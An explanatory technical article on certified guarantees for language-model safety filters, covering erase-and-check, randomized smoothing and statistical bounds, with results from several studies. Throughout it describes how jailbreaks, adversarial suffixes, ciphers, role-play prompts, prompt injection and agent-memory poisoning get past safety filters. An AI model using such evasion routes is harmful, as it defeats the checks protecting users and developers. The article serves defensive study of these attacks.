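# Certified guarantees for language model behaviour under adversarial prompts and context

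## What a certificate for a language model says

A certified guarantee for a language model is a mathematically proven limit on how often the model, or a filter in front of it, can fail under deliberate attack. Researchers first developed such guarantees for image classifiers, whose answers an attacker can change by making small alterations to a picture. Since about 2023 they have tried to extend them to chatbots, where the attack is text in the prompt, in a document the model reads, or in earlier turns of the conversation.

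A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. This is sampling. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of the steps:

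P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the response. Because the model samples each token randomly, the same prompt can give a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Often it is the original request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string that may look like gibberish. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page so that the user's assistant forwards private data or deletes files. Many systems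 add a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe before they reach the model. A judge is a classifier that does the same for the model's responses.

### Measured attack success and proved bounds

Developers and researchers usually report resistance to these attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 prompts, first unmodified and then modified with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, which hints that the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers used. None of the attacks adapted to a model's answers during the test.

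Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Success rose above 90% for most of them. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a case where they think this happened. Against defences that randomly alter the text, their own strong attack left measured robustness above 60%, even with a 20-token suffix. They think 20 tokens are enough to make a safety filter classify a harmful request as harmless, so they attribute the high figure to the randomness obstructing the search. An attack therefore gives an upper limit on robustness, because true robustness may be lower, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

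The rate also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 responses per request to find a success and the other had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results from a February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a prompt injection failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

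Measurement is still useful. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) records a decline in prompt-injection success rates over time, which is real information about the attacks people tried. Developers tend to word such findings carefully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That statement would still be true if such a jailbreak existed and the testers had missed it.

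### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proved bound on a model's or filter's behaviour that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. To judge a certificate, a reader needs to know which event it bounds, which inputs it covers, where the randomness comes from, and the confidence level.

A result from Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, shows all of them, though it certifies bad behaviour. For each of five open-weight models, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in a certain collection make the model leak an email address with probability above 10%. The event is a response containing one of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email. Each input pairs one of 50 base requests with an adversarial system prompt (background instructions that push the model to misbehave). The randomness comes from the model's sampling at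 temperature 1 and from the draw of 300 prompts from the collection. The 95% confidence applies only to the draw of prompts, because Wadhwa and colleagues bound each prompt's leak probability by adding up token probabilities directly.

Changing any part produces a claim that nobody has proved. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 tokens in this test, so their result doesn't cover leaks after the sixteenth token or at another temperature. The second part, the inputs, connects the certificate to its threat model, which states what the attacker can see, change and repeat. Most disagreement over whether a given certificate is useful is about that part.

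### Every prompt, or the average prompt

Certificates cover inputs in two quite different ways. A worst-case guarantee has the form

for every x′ in B(x): P(harm | x′) ≤ ε

where x is an original prompt, B(x) is a set of altered versions of it, and ε is the bound. B(x) might contain x followed by any string of up to 20 tokens. The attacker may choose the member of B(x) that does the most damage, with full knowledge of the model, and the bound still holds. A distributional guarantee has the form

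P(harm) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

where D is a fixed probability distribution over prompts. This probability averages over prompts as well as over the model's sampling.

Suppose D contains only two prompts. Prompt A, a question about baking bread, comes up 99% of the time and never produces a harmful response. Prompt B, a working jailbreak, comes up 1% of the time and always produces one. The harmful-output probability under D is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the distributional guarantee holds with ε = 1%. An attacker who knows prompt B can send it and succeed every time. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only prompts drawn at random from D.

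The best possible worst-case guarantee over the same two prompts is ε = 1, which is vacuous because every probability is at most 1. A worst-case bound does, however, imply a bound on the average. If P(harm | x′) ≤ ε for every prompt in a set, the average over any distribution on that set is also at most ε, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Worst-case guarantees are therefore stronger when both kinds cover the same prompts, but they are much harder to get. In practice, researchers get them by making B(x) small.

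Distributional guarantees suit risks that don't involve an adversary. For example, a company may want to know how often its assistant gives dangerous medical advice to ordinary customers. The prompts those customers send roughly define the distribution D, and no one is searching it for the worst prompt.

### What a clean test proves

Many certificates use the number of failures in a test to bound the true probability of failure. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. A test with no failures is its simplest case and the one that matters most here.

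Suppose a tester draws n responses independently, each with the same unknown probability p of being harmful, and finds no harmful ones. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make it very unlikely, so the tester rules out every p for which the chance falls below some small number δ. The largest p left standing solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), with confidence 1 − δ

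For δ = 0.05, this upper limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.99%. If there are k failures, the limit is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures equals δ. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The bound on harm is ε, here 0.99%, while δ is the allowed chance that an unlucky test produces a false bound, here 5%. In the two-prompt example, the true rate is 1%, and 300 independent draws from D miss prompt B altogether with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. When this happens, the tester sees no harmful outputs and certifies a limit of 0.99%, slightly below the true rate.

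Medicine has long used this formula. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to plan a trial of a treatment to prevent hearing loss from a cancer drug, where up to 31% of patients might otherwise lose hearing. Seven patients with no hearing loss are enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the rate is below 31%. They also warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because so small a sample showed no harm. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the more familiar textbook interval, which is based on the central limit theorem, shrinks towards zero width as the observed failure rate approaches zero, so a short test with no failures would seem to establish perfect safety.

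Rare harms make the method expensive. A limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean responses, and a service that answers ten million requests a day could stay within that limit and still produce a thousand harmful responses daily. Small tests prove very little. In one experiment Nazeri and colleagues allowed themselves 1,000 generated tokens, which buys roughly a dozen responses. They saw no harm in any of them, and the upper limit came out at 26.4%. (They used a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the error allowance between its two ends and turns 3/n into about 3.7/n.)

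Searching for a good result before certifying it also weakens the guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers choosing among N candidate instruction prompts for a safety filter. Trying more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides the error allowance δ by N. With 20 candidates and 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence rises from 0.99% to about 2%.

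### Harmful according to whom

In all these formulas, "harmful" means "labelled harmful by some classifier or person". Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They fix a checking program for each task and prove their bounds relative to it.

The label can be crude. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three packages. Some of the responses they counted warned that such hacking is illegal, then listed a common networking tool. The bounds from that experiment are sound, but they only cover whether a response names one of the three packages.

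People can still disagree about more careful labels. Maple and colleagues found that studies define a successful jailbreak differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require that the answer serve the harmful purpose. When nine reviewers applied the benchmark's own standard to 40 responses, they agreed fairly well on the final verdict (reliability score 0.88). They agreed less on its two component questions, whether a response treats the harm as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gives usable help (0.63). The language models used as judges tended to label safe responses unsafe.

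Chouldechova and colleagues work out what such errors do to a measured rate. Let α be the true rate of harmful responses, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then

P(labelled harmful) = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

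The same formula converts a certificate about labels into one about harm. If the labelled rate is at most ε, then α is at most ε/t. A certified labelled rate of 1% therefore bounds the harmful rate at 1.25% if the judge catches 80% of harmful responses, and at 10% if it catches a tenth of them. But t can fall under attack. Jailbreaks often ask for the answer in a cipher or inside computer code, and a judge that cannot decode the answer catches few harmful responses. If an attacker can push t towards zero, the certificate about labels still holds but no longer limits the true rate of harm.

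### Why nobody checks every prompt

The most direct proof would go through every response to every prompt and add up the probabilities. This is infeasible even for one prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰ possible responses of 128 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues make progress on single prompts by following the most probable continuations first and treating the rest as unknown. They did this for responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required grows with length.

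The number of possible prompts makes the problem harder. Adding any 20 tokens to the end of one request gives 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, and a bound for one of them does not carry over to another that differs by a single token, because that change can turn a refusal into an answer. Verification tools for smaller neural networks can check whole sets of inputs at once. But Wadhwa and colleagues note that those tools target deterministic networks, while a language model makes a random choice at every step and feeds it back in as input. Chen and colleagues write that exact worst-case verification of modern architectures remains difficult to scale.

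Published certificates prove something narrower than a worst-case guarantee for the whole system. Some give a worst-case guarantee for something easier to certify, such as a safety filter that uses randomized smoothing, which averages the filter's verdict over random edits to the prompt. Others cover the whole system but not the worst case, and rely on an assumption such as exchangeability, which means that swapping test examples with those met in deployment would not change their joint distribution.

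## Erase-and-check, which filters every shortened version of a prompt

Erase-and-check is a way of running a safety filter so that an attacker cannot hide a harmful request from it by adding a few tokens. Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper (revised in 2025) and presented it as the first defence against adversarial prompts with a certificate. They also tested a filter without erase-and-check. It caught every harmful request in their test set, but when they attacked it with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated search for adversarial suffixes, twelve added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

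### The procedure and its proof

The simplest version deals with suffixes. The operator sets d, the maximum number of tokens to erase. The procedure then runs the filter on the whole input, the input without its last token, the input without its last two tokens, and so on, up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these d + 1 versions harmful, the procedure labels the input harmful.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and appends a suffix α of at most d tokens. One of the versions has exactly the tokens of α erased, and that version is P. If α is six nonsense tokens, for instance, the filter sees the original request when the procedure erases six. So if the filter flags P on its own, erase-and-check must flag P + α. In general,

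P(erase-and-check flags P + α) ≥ P(filter flags P), for every α of at most d tokens

where the probability is over any randomness in the filter. Averaging both sides over a collection of harmful requests gives the published theorem: the detection rate under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack. This is a worst-case guarantee over suffixes, since the attacker may know the filter and tailor a suffix to each request. Over requests it is only an average.

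A tester can compute the certificate without running an attack, by running the filter on unmodified harmful requests and counting how many it flags. The certified rate is the same for every d. A larger d extends the certificate to longer suffixes, but it requires more checks and causes more false alarms.

Soheil Feizi, one of the method's inventors, describes it as an adaptation of de-randomized smoothing, a rival approach that labels an input by taking a vote over altered versions of it. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check can block a prompt when only one version is flagged, because an attacker gains by making a harmful prompt look safe but not by getting a safe prompt blocked.

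### Tokens added in the middle

Kumar and colleagues also define two broader threat models, in which the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the request, not only at the end. In insertion, the attacker adds one unbroken block of tokens, and in infusion, the attacker scatters individual tokens throughout the request. The same proof holds as long as the procedure tries erasing each set of tokens the attacker could have added, because one of those erasures restores P. But the number of checks changes greatly. In the table, n is the length of the input the filter receives, including anything the attacker added.

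| Mode | What the procedure erases | Number of checks | n = 50, d = 3 | n = 50, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | up to d tokens from the end | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Insertion | any one block of up to d tokens | 1 + d(2n − d + 1)/2 | 148 | 811 |
| Infusion | any set of up to d tokens | C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) | 20,876 | about 10¹⁴ |

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. For infusion with 50 tokens and d = 3, the sum is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876. Kumar and colleagues also extend the insertion mode to several blocks, and the exponent in the number of versions to check grows with the number of blocks.

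### Certified detection rates

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520. The first was Llama 2, a general chat model from Meta, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and to choose "not harmful" when a request was unclear or too short. It flagged 92% of the requests. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained as a classifier. It flagged all 120 requests held out from its training and validation data. By the theorem, 92% and 100% are also the certified rates in all three modes.

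The 100% detection rate was measured on 120 test requests. The Clopper–Pearson formula converts this to a rate of at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence, for new requests drawn from the same source. Even this bound may be too high. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that many existing sets of harmful requests contain duplicates. If AdvBench does too, some test requests may nearly repeat ones from the training data.

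The filter's accuracy limits what the certificate can guarantee. Chao and colleagues ran erase-and-check with d = 20 and a different filter, Llama Guard, against jailbreaks that had worked on undefended models. GCG suffixes still succeeded on 17% of requests to the open model Vicuna. An attack that combines a hand-written template with a randomly searched suffix succeeded on 8% to 25% of requests, depending on the model. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only the accuracy the filter achieves on the plain request and doesn't cover templates longer than d tokens. Llama Guard was also a weak classifier in the benchmark's own tests. When used to judge responses, it missed 61% of those that human labellers had marked as harmful. The attacks weren't adapted to the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might have done better.

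### False alarms

The theorem does not limit how many safe prompts the procedure blocks. A filter that flags everything has a certified rate of 100%. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two other defences that behaved much like this, stopping every harmful request but also refusing all 250 harmless ones. A certified rate therefore means little unless the false alarm rate is also known.

Every additional check gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of safe texts, and d = 20 in suffix mode. If the 21 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

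1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

The checks are not independent, because neighbouring versions share almost all their tokens and a filter will tend to judge them alike. If each check has a 1% error rate, the share of prompts with at least one error lies between 1%, when all the errors fall on the same prompts, and 21%, when no two fall on the same prompt.

Kumar and colleagues measured much better results than the independent calculation suggests. In suffix mode, with d up to 30, the procedure passed more than 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT had an advantage because its training data included shortened safe prompts labelled "safe". With Llama 2, accuracy fell faster in insertion mode, which has more versions to misjudge. The safe prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them on subjects such as Marie Curie and the history of the World Wide Web, and they averaged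 about 14 tokens.

Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself, however good the filter is. A filter should flag "Explain how to make a bomb", so erase-and-check must flag "Explain how to make a bomb costume for Halloween", which only adds a short suffix. In insertion mode it must also flag "Never explain how to make a bomb", since erasing the first word leaves the harmful request.

Mia and colleagues tested the defence on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, the defence raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 8.0% to 46.8%. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose only from 2.4% to 2.8%. Because the false alarm rate can differ this much between models, an operator has to measure it on their own system rather than rely on a published figure.

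### Running time and the faster versions

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, object that erase-and-check needs many passes through a model and say the computation required grows exponentially. That is a reasonable description of infusion mode, but suffix mode needs one more check for each additional token of protection.

In insertion mode, the published times barely increase with d, mostly because the test prompts were so short. On a single A100 GPU, DistilBERT took 0.28 seconds per prompt for d = 10 and 0.30 seconds for d = 30. A 14-token prompt has 95 blocks of up to 10 tokens and 105 blocks of any length, so raising d above 10 adds at most 10 more. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is common when someone pastes in a document, requires 29,566 checks for d = 30.

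Infusion was slow even on short prompts. DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds to cover two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Covering six tokens in a 50-token input takes about 18 million checks. Llama 2 was so much slower that Kumar and colleagues stopped at three tokens.

They also offer three faster versions, which they tested against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens aimed at the DistilBERT filter:

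- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With 30% of them it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts, in under 0.03 seconds each.
- GreedyEC repeatedly erases whichever token's removal makes the text look most harmful to the filter. Nine rounds caught more than 94%, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts.
- GradEC uses the filter's gradients (how its verdict responds to small changes in the input) to decide what to erase. After 100 rounds it caught 76%.

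All three variants lose the certificate because they may never check the one shortened version that equals P, so these percentages are only measurements. With a 30% sample, the original argument shows only that RandEC checks P with probability about 0.3. RandEC did far better in the test because the filter also flagged many versions close to P. An attacker who designed suffixes against RandEC itself might find some that keep the filter from flagging those versions.

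### Requests that no erasure restores

The certificate applies only if the original request survives intact inside the attacker's prompt, with at most d tokens added. If d = 20 and the suffix has 25 tokens, even the shortest version still ends in five of the attacker's tokens, and nobody has proved how the filter will label it. Counting in tokens also leaves a small gap in the guarantee. If a request ends in "car" and the attacker types "pet" straight after it, the tokenizer may encode "carpet" as a single token, and erasing whole tokens cannot recover "car".

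Most jailbreaks that people write by hand don't fit the threat model. A paraphrase replaces the tokens of the request. A cipher replaces all of them, so every shortened version is also ciphertext. In a role-play prompt, the harmful purpose may come from the whole story rather than from any sentence the filter would recognise. An attacker can also split a request over several messages so that none contains all of it, and guarantees for conversations need different methods. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request to future work.

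In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreaks of this sort, including role-play and invented personas, on six open-weight models. The average success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether the procedure erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, so only the other two could improve, but erasing more should still have helped if the jailbreaks had contained a removable part.

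Mia and colleagues found more mixed results with nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Erase-and-check lowered the average success rate from 34.0% to 21.1%. Success fell from 40% to zero for a cipher attack, which the certificate doesn't cover. It rose from 22% to 28% for PAIR and from 40% to 44% for TAP, two attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. With 50 requests per attack, those rises amount to only three requests and two. GCG, the kind of attack the certificate was built for, failed on every request even without the defence.

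Even where the certificate applies, it covers only the filter's label, not the language model's output. If the system blocks every prompt that erase-and-check flags, then with the Llama 2 filter at most 8% of the AdvBench requests could lead to a harmful response, whatever suffix of up to d tokens the attacker adds. This limit doesn't apply to prompts that contain no request the filter recognises as harmful, and the model may answer one of those harmfully.

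A filter on the user's prompt also does not control text that reaches the model by another route. Mia and colleagues tested an attack called MINJA, which plants malicious content in an AI agent's long-term memory. Erase-and-check reduced harmful final responses from 17.3% to 5.8%, but the share of memory entries rated unsafe fell only from 93.2% to 91.1%, and the agent retrieved the planted content every time.

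## Randomized smoothing of a safety filter against a few changed tokens

Erase-and-check has no guarantee once an attacker replaces a token of the original request, because erasing tokens cannot restore the one that was replaced. Randomized smoothing, which averages the filter's verdicts over many randomly altered copies of the prompt, covers replacements. If the attacker changes only a few tokens, many of the altered copies are the same as they would have been without the change, so the average can change only by a limited amount. This limit can be proved without knowing how the filter works.

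### Averaging over noise in images

The method comes from image classification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel, recording the classifier's answer, and repeating with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer. Others had proved looser guarantees for this technique, and Cohen and colleagues found the tightest possible one.

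Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one comes up with probability p under the noise. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every alteration of the picture smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

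The tester knows only that the classifier answers correctly on a share p of the noisy copies. Among all classifiers with that property, Cohen and colleagues identify the one that does worst after the attacker has shifted the picture. If even that one still answers correctly more than half the time, the real classifier must too. Because the proof uses no other information about the classifier, it works for networks far too large to verify directly.

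The noise makes the classifier less accurate. On photographs from ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% correctly and certified the correct label up to a radius of 0.5 for 49%. To reach a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues had to raise σ to 1. Accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of pictures had a certificate that large.

### The bound for masked text

Randomized smoothing for text commonly hides tokens at random. Gaussian noise doesn't carry over directly from images because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel can. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the relevant bound for images against an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, and their proof also works for tokens.

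Take a prompt x of N tokens. The noise keeps k of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. The smoothed score g(x) is the share of all such masked copies that the filter flags as harmful. An attacker now replaces r tokens, which gives x′. Whenever the kept positions miss all r edits, the masked copy of x′ is identical to the masked copy of x, and the filter treats them identically. There are C(N,k) ways to choose the kept positions, and C(N−r,k) of them avoid the edits, so this happens with probability

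ρ = C(N−r, k) / C(N, k)

For the remaining share 1 − ρ, the proof assumes the worst: the filter flagged every one of those copies before the attack and flags none of them afterwards. Therefore

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − ρ)

If the system blocks prompts that score at least a threshold τ, the certified radius is the largest r for which the right-hand side is at least τ.

For example, let N = 20, k = 5 and τ = 0.5, and suppose the filter flags 98% of the masked copies of a harmful request. Two edits give ρ = 0.55 and a guaranteed score of 0.53. Three edits give ρ = 0.40 and a guaranteed score of only 0.38, which is below τ, so the certified radius is 2. This radius requires the filter to recognise the request almost every time from a quarter of its tokens.

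With a single edit, 1 − ρ is exactly k/N, the share of tokens kept. A majority vote therefore can't be certified against even one edit unless the noise hides more than half of the prompt. Image classifiers can still work with that much hidden, but a short request has much less redundancy than an image. Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, and their classifier was still right about 97% of the time, with a median certified radius of 8 pixels.

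A 100-token prompt with 30 tokens kept has about 3 × 10²⁵ masked copies, too many to run the filter on them all. The tester instead draws a random sample and uses the Clopper–Pearson lower limit in place of g(x). The deployed system also has to sample. The guarantee applies to the exact average for x′, which the system can only estimate, so it has a further chance of error each time it judges a prompt.

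### Certified radii for safety filters

Chen and colleagues extend the worst-case argument to other kinds of noise by treating it as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that the noise produces it from the attacked prompt. A hypothetical worst filter keeps the total value of the texts it flags as low as possible by flagging those with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, until their weights add up to the known clean score. The total value of the flagged texts is the guaranteed score under attack, and it is the best guarantee possible from the clean score alone.

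They solve the problem for two kinds of noise. The first masks each token independently with probability β. If p is the clean score and d the number of edits, the result is

g(x′) ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

This bound replaces ρ in the earlier one with β^d, the chance that the noise masks every edited token. The second kind of noise replaces each token, with probability β, with a random one from the vocabulary. Under mild conditions, its guarantee is at least as good as that of masking at the same clean score, because a random replacement can restore the original token, though this is very unlikely with a large vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds at twelve settings with 50,257 possible tokens, the certified radius differed in only one.

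Chen and colleagues use β = 0.1 in their main experiments, which leaves most of the request readable. But under masking, even a prompt with a perfect clean score is guaranteed a score of only 0.1 after one edit and 0.01 after two, so a threshold of 0.5 would certify nothing. They instead set the threshold at 0.000046, so the system blocks a prompt if the filter flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. If the clean score is 0.999, the score after two edits is at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, well above the threshold. After three edits, the guaranteed minimum is zero, so the radius is 2.

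On 50 AdvBench requests, with a million noisy copies of each, the average certified radius with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the filter was 2.02 tokens when the noise replaced tokens and 2.00 when it masked them. With Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.54 and 1.82 respectively, and with Vicuna they were about 1. Computing all the certificates took roughly two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

These radii depend on the very low threshold. For a mix of three filters under masking noise, the average radius was 1.64 at the chosen threshold, 0.89 at a threshold of 0.01, and zero at 0.1. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. When the filter flagged none of a prompt's copies, the formula for a clean test gave an upper limit of 0.000046 on that prompt's score, at 99% confidence. They note that this doesn't establish a false alarm rate for other harmless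 prompts.

Harmless prompts could plausibly exceed the threshold. For example, if "How do I kill a Python process?" is counted as eight tokens and β = 0.1, about one masked copy in 190 hides only the words "Python" and "process". If the filter flags just one in a hundred of those copies, the score is at least 0.000053, which is enough for the system to block the question.

The low threshold also means that running the filter takes a lot of computation. If a harmful prompt's score is at the threshold, the system needs about 100,000 noisy copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one that the filter flags. Many certified prompts would have higher scores and need fewer copies, but the operator doesn't know in advance which ones.

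### How much noise the filter can take

Language models often read damaged text badly, so Chen and colleagues added a step between the noise and the filter in which a second model reconstructs the prompt. This repair can remove the evidence of harm that the filter needs. In one of their examples, it changed a request to "hack into a corporate network" into a harmless request to "log into" one. Small chat models failed at the repair. Vicuna tended to repeat its instructions, and the certified radius was zero with either Vicuna or Llama-3. For the main results, Chen and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which is trained to restore corrupted text.

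More noise strengthens the bound for a given clean score, but it lowers that score by destroying the words that reveal the harm. Which effect is larger depends on where the noise falls. The table gives the average certified radius for the Llama-3-8B filter with random replacement.

| Noise level β | Edits anywhere in the prompt | Edits in the suffix setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 6.41 |
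| 0.5 | 0.66 | 11.47 |
| 1 | 0 | unlimited |

In the suffix setting, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added 20 copies of a padding string to the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. The often-quoted radius of 6.41 means that an attacker may replace about six tokens in that noisy region. It is not a guarantee against arbitrary six-token suffixes, and it assumes that the attacker leaves the first ten tokens alone. At β = 1 the filter's verdict depends only on those ten tokens, so the radius is unlimited, but the filter also ignores any harmless explanation that follows them.

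All of these certificates cover only token replacements. An attacker who inserts one token at the start shifts every later token by one position, so a position-by-position comparison may count the whole prompt as changed. Chen and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work.

### CluCERT and ordinary language tasks

Smoothing can also be applied to tasks unrelated to harmful requests. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change whether a language model classifies the sentence as positive.

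Their method first has a language model cut the text down to its most important words. It then hides some of these at random, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and groups the resulting sentences by meaning. It takes a majority vote over the model's answers for the largest group only. With GPT-3.5, the average reported radius was 1.58 words for judging the sentiment of short reviews, 3.51 for sorting news articles by topic, and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

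Those figures are less well supported than the masking bound. Wang and colleagues multiply the maximum shift 1 − ρ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the radius larger. γ is the highest probability, over all possible edits, that the answer changes when an edited word is among those kept. Computing it would require searching through every edit, so they use the model's clean score instead. This assumes that whether the kept words include an edit is roughly independent of the model's answer. That assumption is least plausible under attack, because an attacker will pick exactly the words on which the answer depends.

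Two further gaps mean that the reported radii are better read as estimates than as certificates. First, the proof needs the filled-in words to depend only on the words that remain visible. If the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word, as the paper's illustration suggests, the attacker's word still influences the copy even when masked. Second, the radius counts edits to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and may change which words are kept when it is shortened.

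### Auditing a reported radius of 14.6 tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. They mask part of the user's message but leave the system prompt intact, and fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text. The system then takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. When 70% of the user's tokens are kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens on prompts attacked with GCG, about seven times the GPT-4o result above.

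The claim can be checked with the masking bound. Let p_A be the probability of the winning verdict and p_B that of the other one. The theorem as printed certifies the verdict against r edits if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

The proof proceeds correctly at first. An attack can lower p_A by at most 1 − ρ and raise p_B by at most 1 − ρ, so the winner stays ahead if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

Cheng and colleagues' theorem does not follow from the condition in their proof, because the two right-hand sides differ by exactly 1. The condition in the proof is correct and matches the one Levine and Feizi had derived for images.

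At 70% retention, one edit gives ρ = 0.3. The printed theorem requires a margin above 0.4, which a good filter can easily reach. The correct condition requires a margin above 1.4, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the certified radius is zero.

A counterexample shows that the printed theorem is false, not just badly derived. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request if it sees one trigger word and refuses otherwise. The original request doesn't contain the trigger, so the model refuses every masked copy, the margin is 1, and the printed theorem certifies the refusal against one edit. If an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the masked copies contain it, and the majority vote changes to compliance. Cheng and colleagues describe such a model themselves to argue that their bound is tight.

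The table shows radii recomputed for a message of 100 tokens. The third column assumes a perfect model with a margin of 1, so real radii can only be lower. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that measures how useful the model remains.

| Tokens kept | Margin needed for one edit | Largest possible radius | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
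| 30% | 0.6 | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
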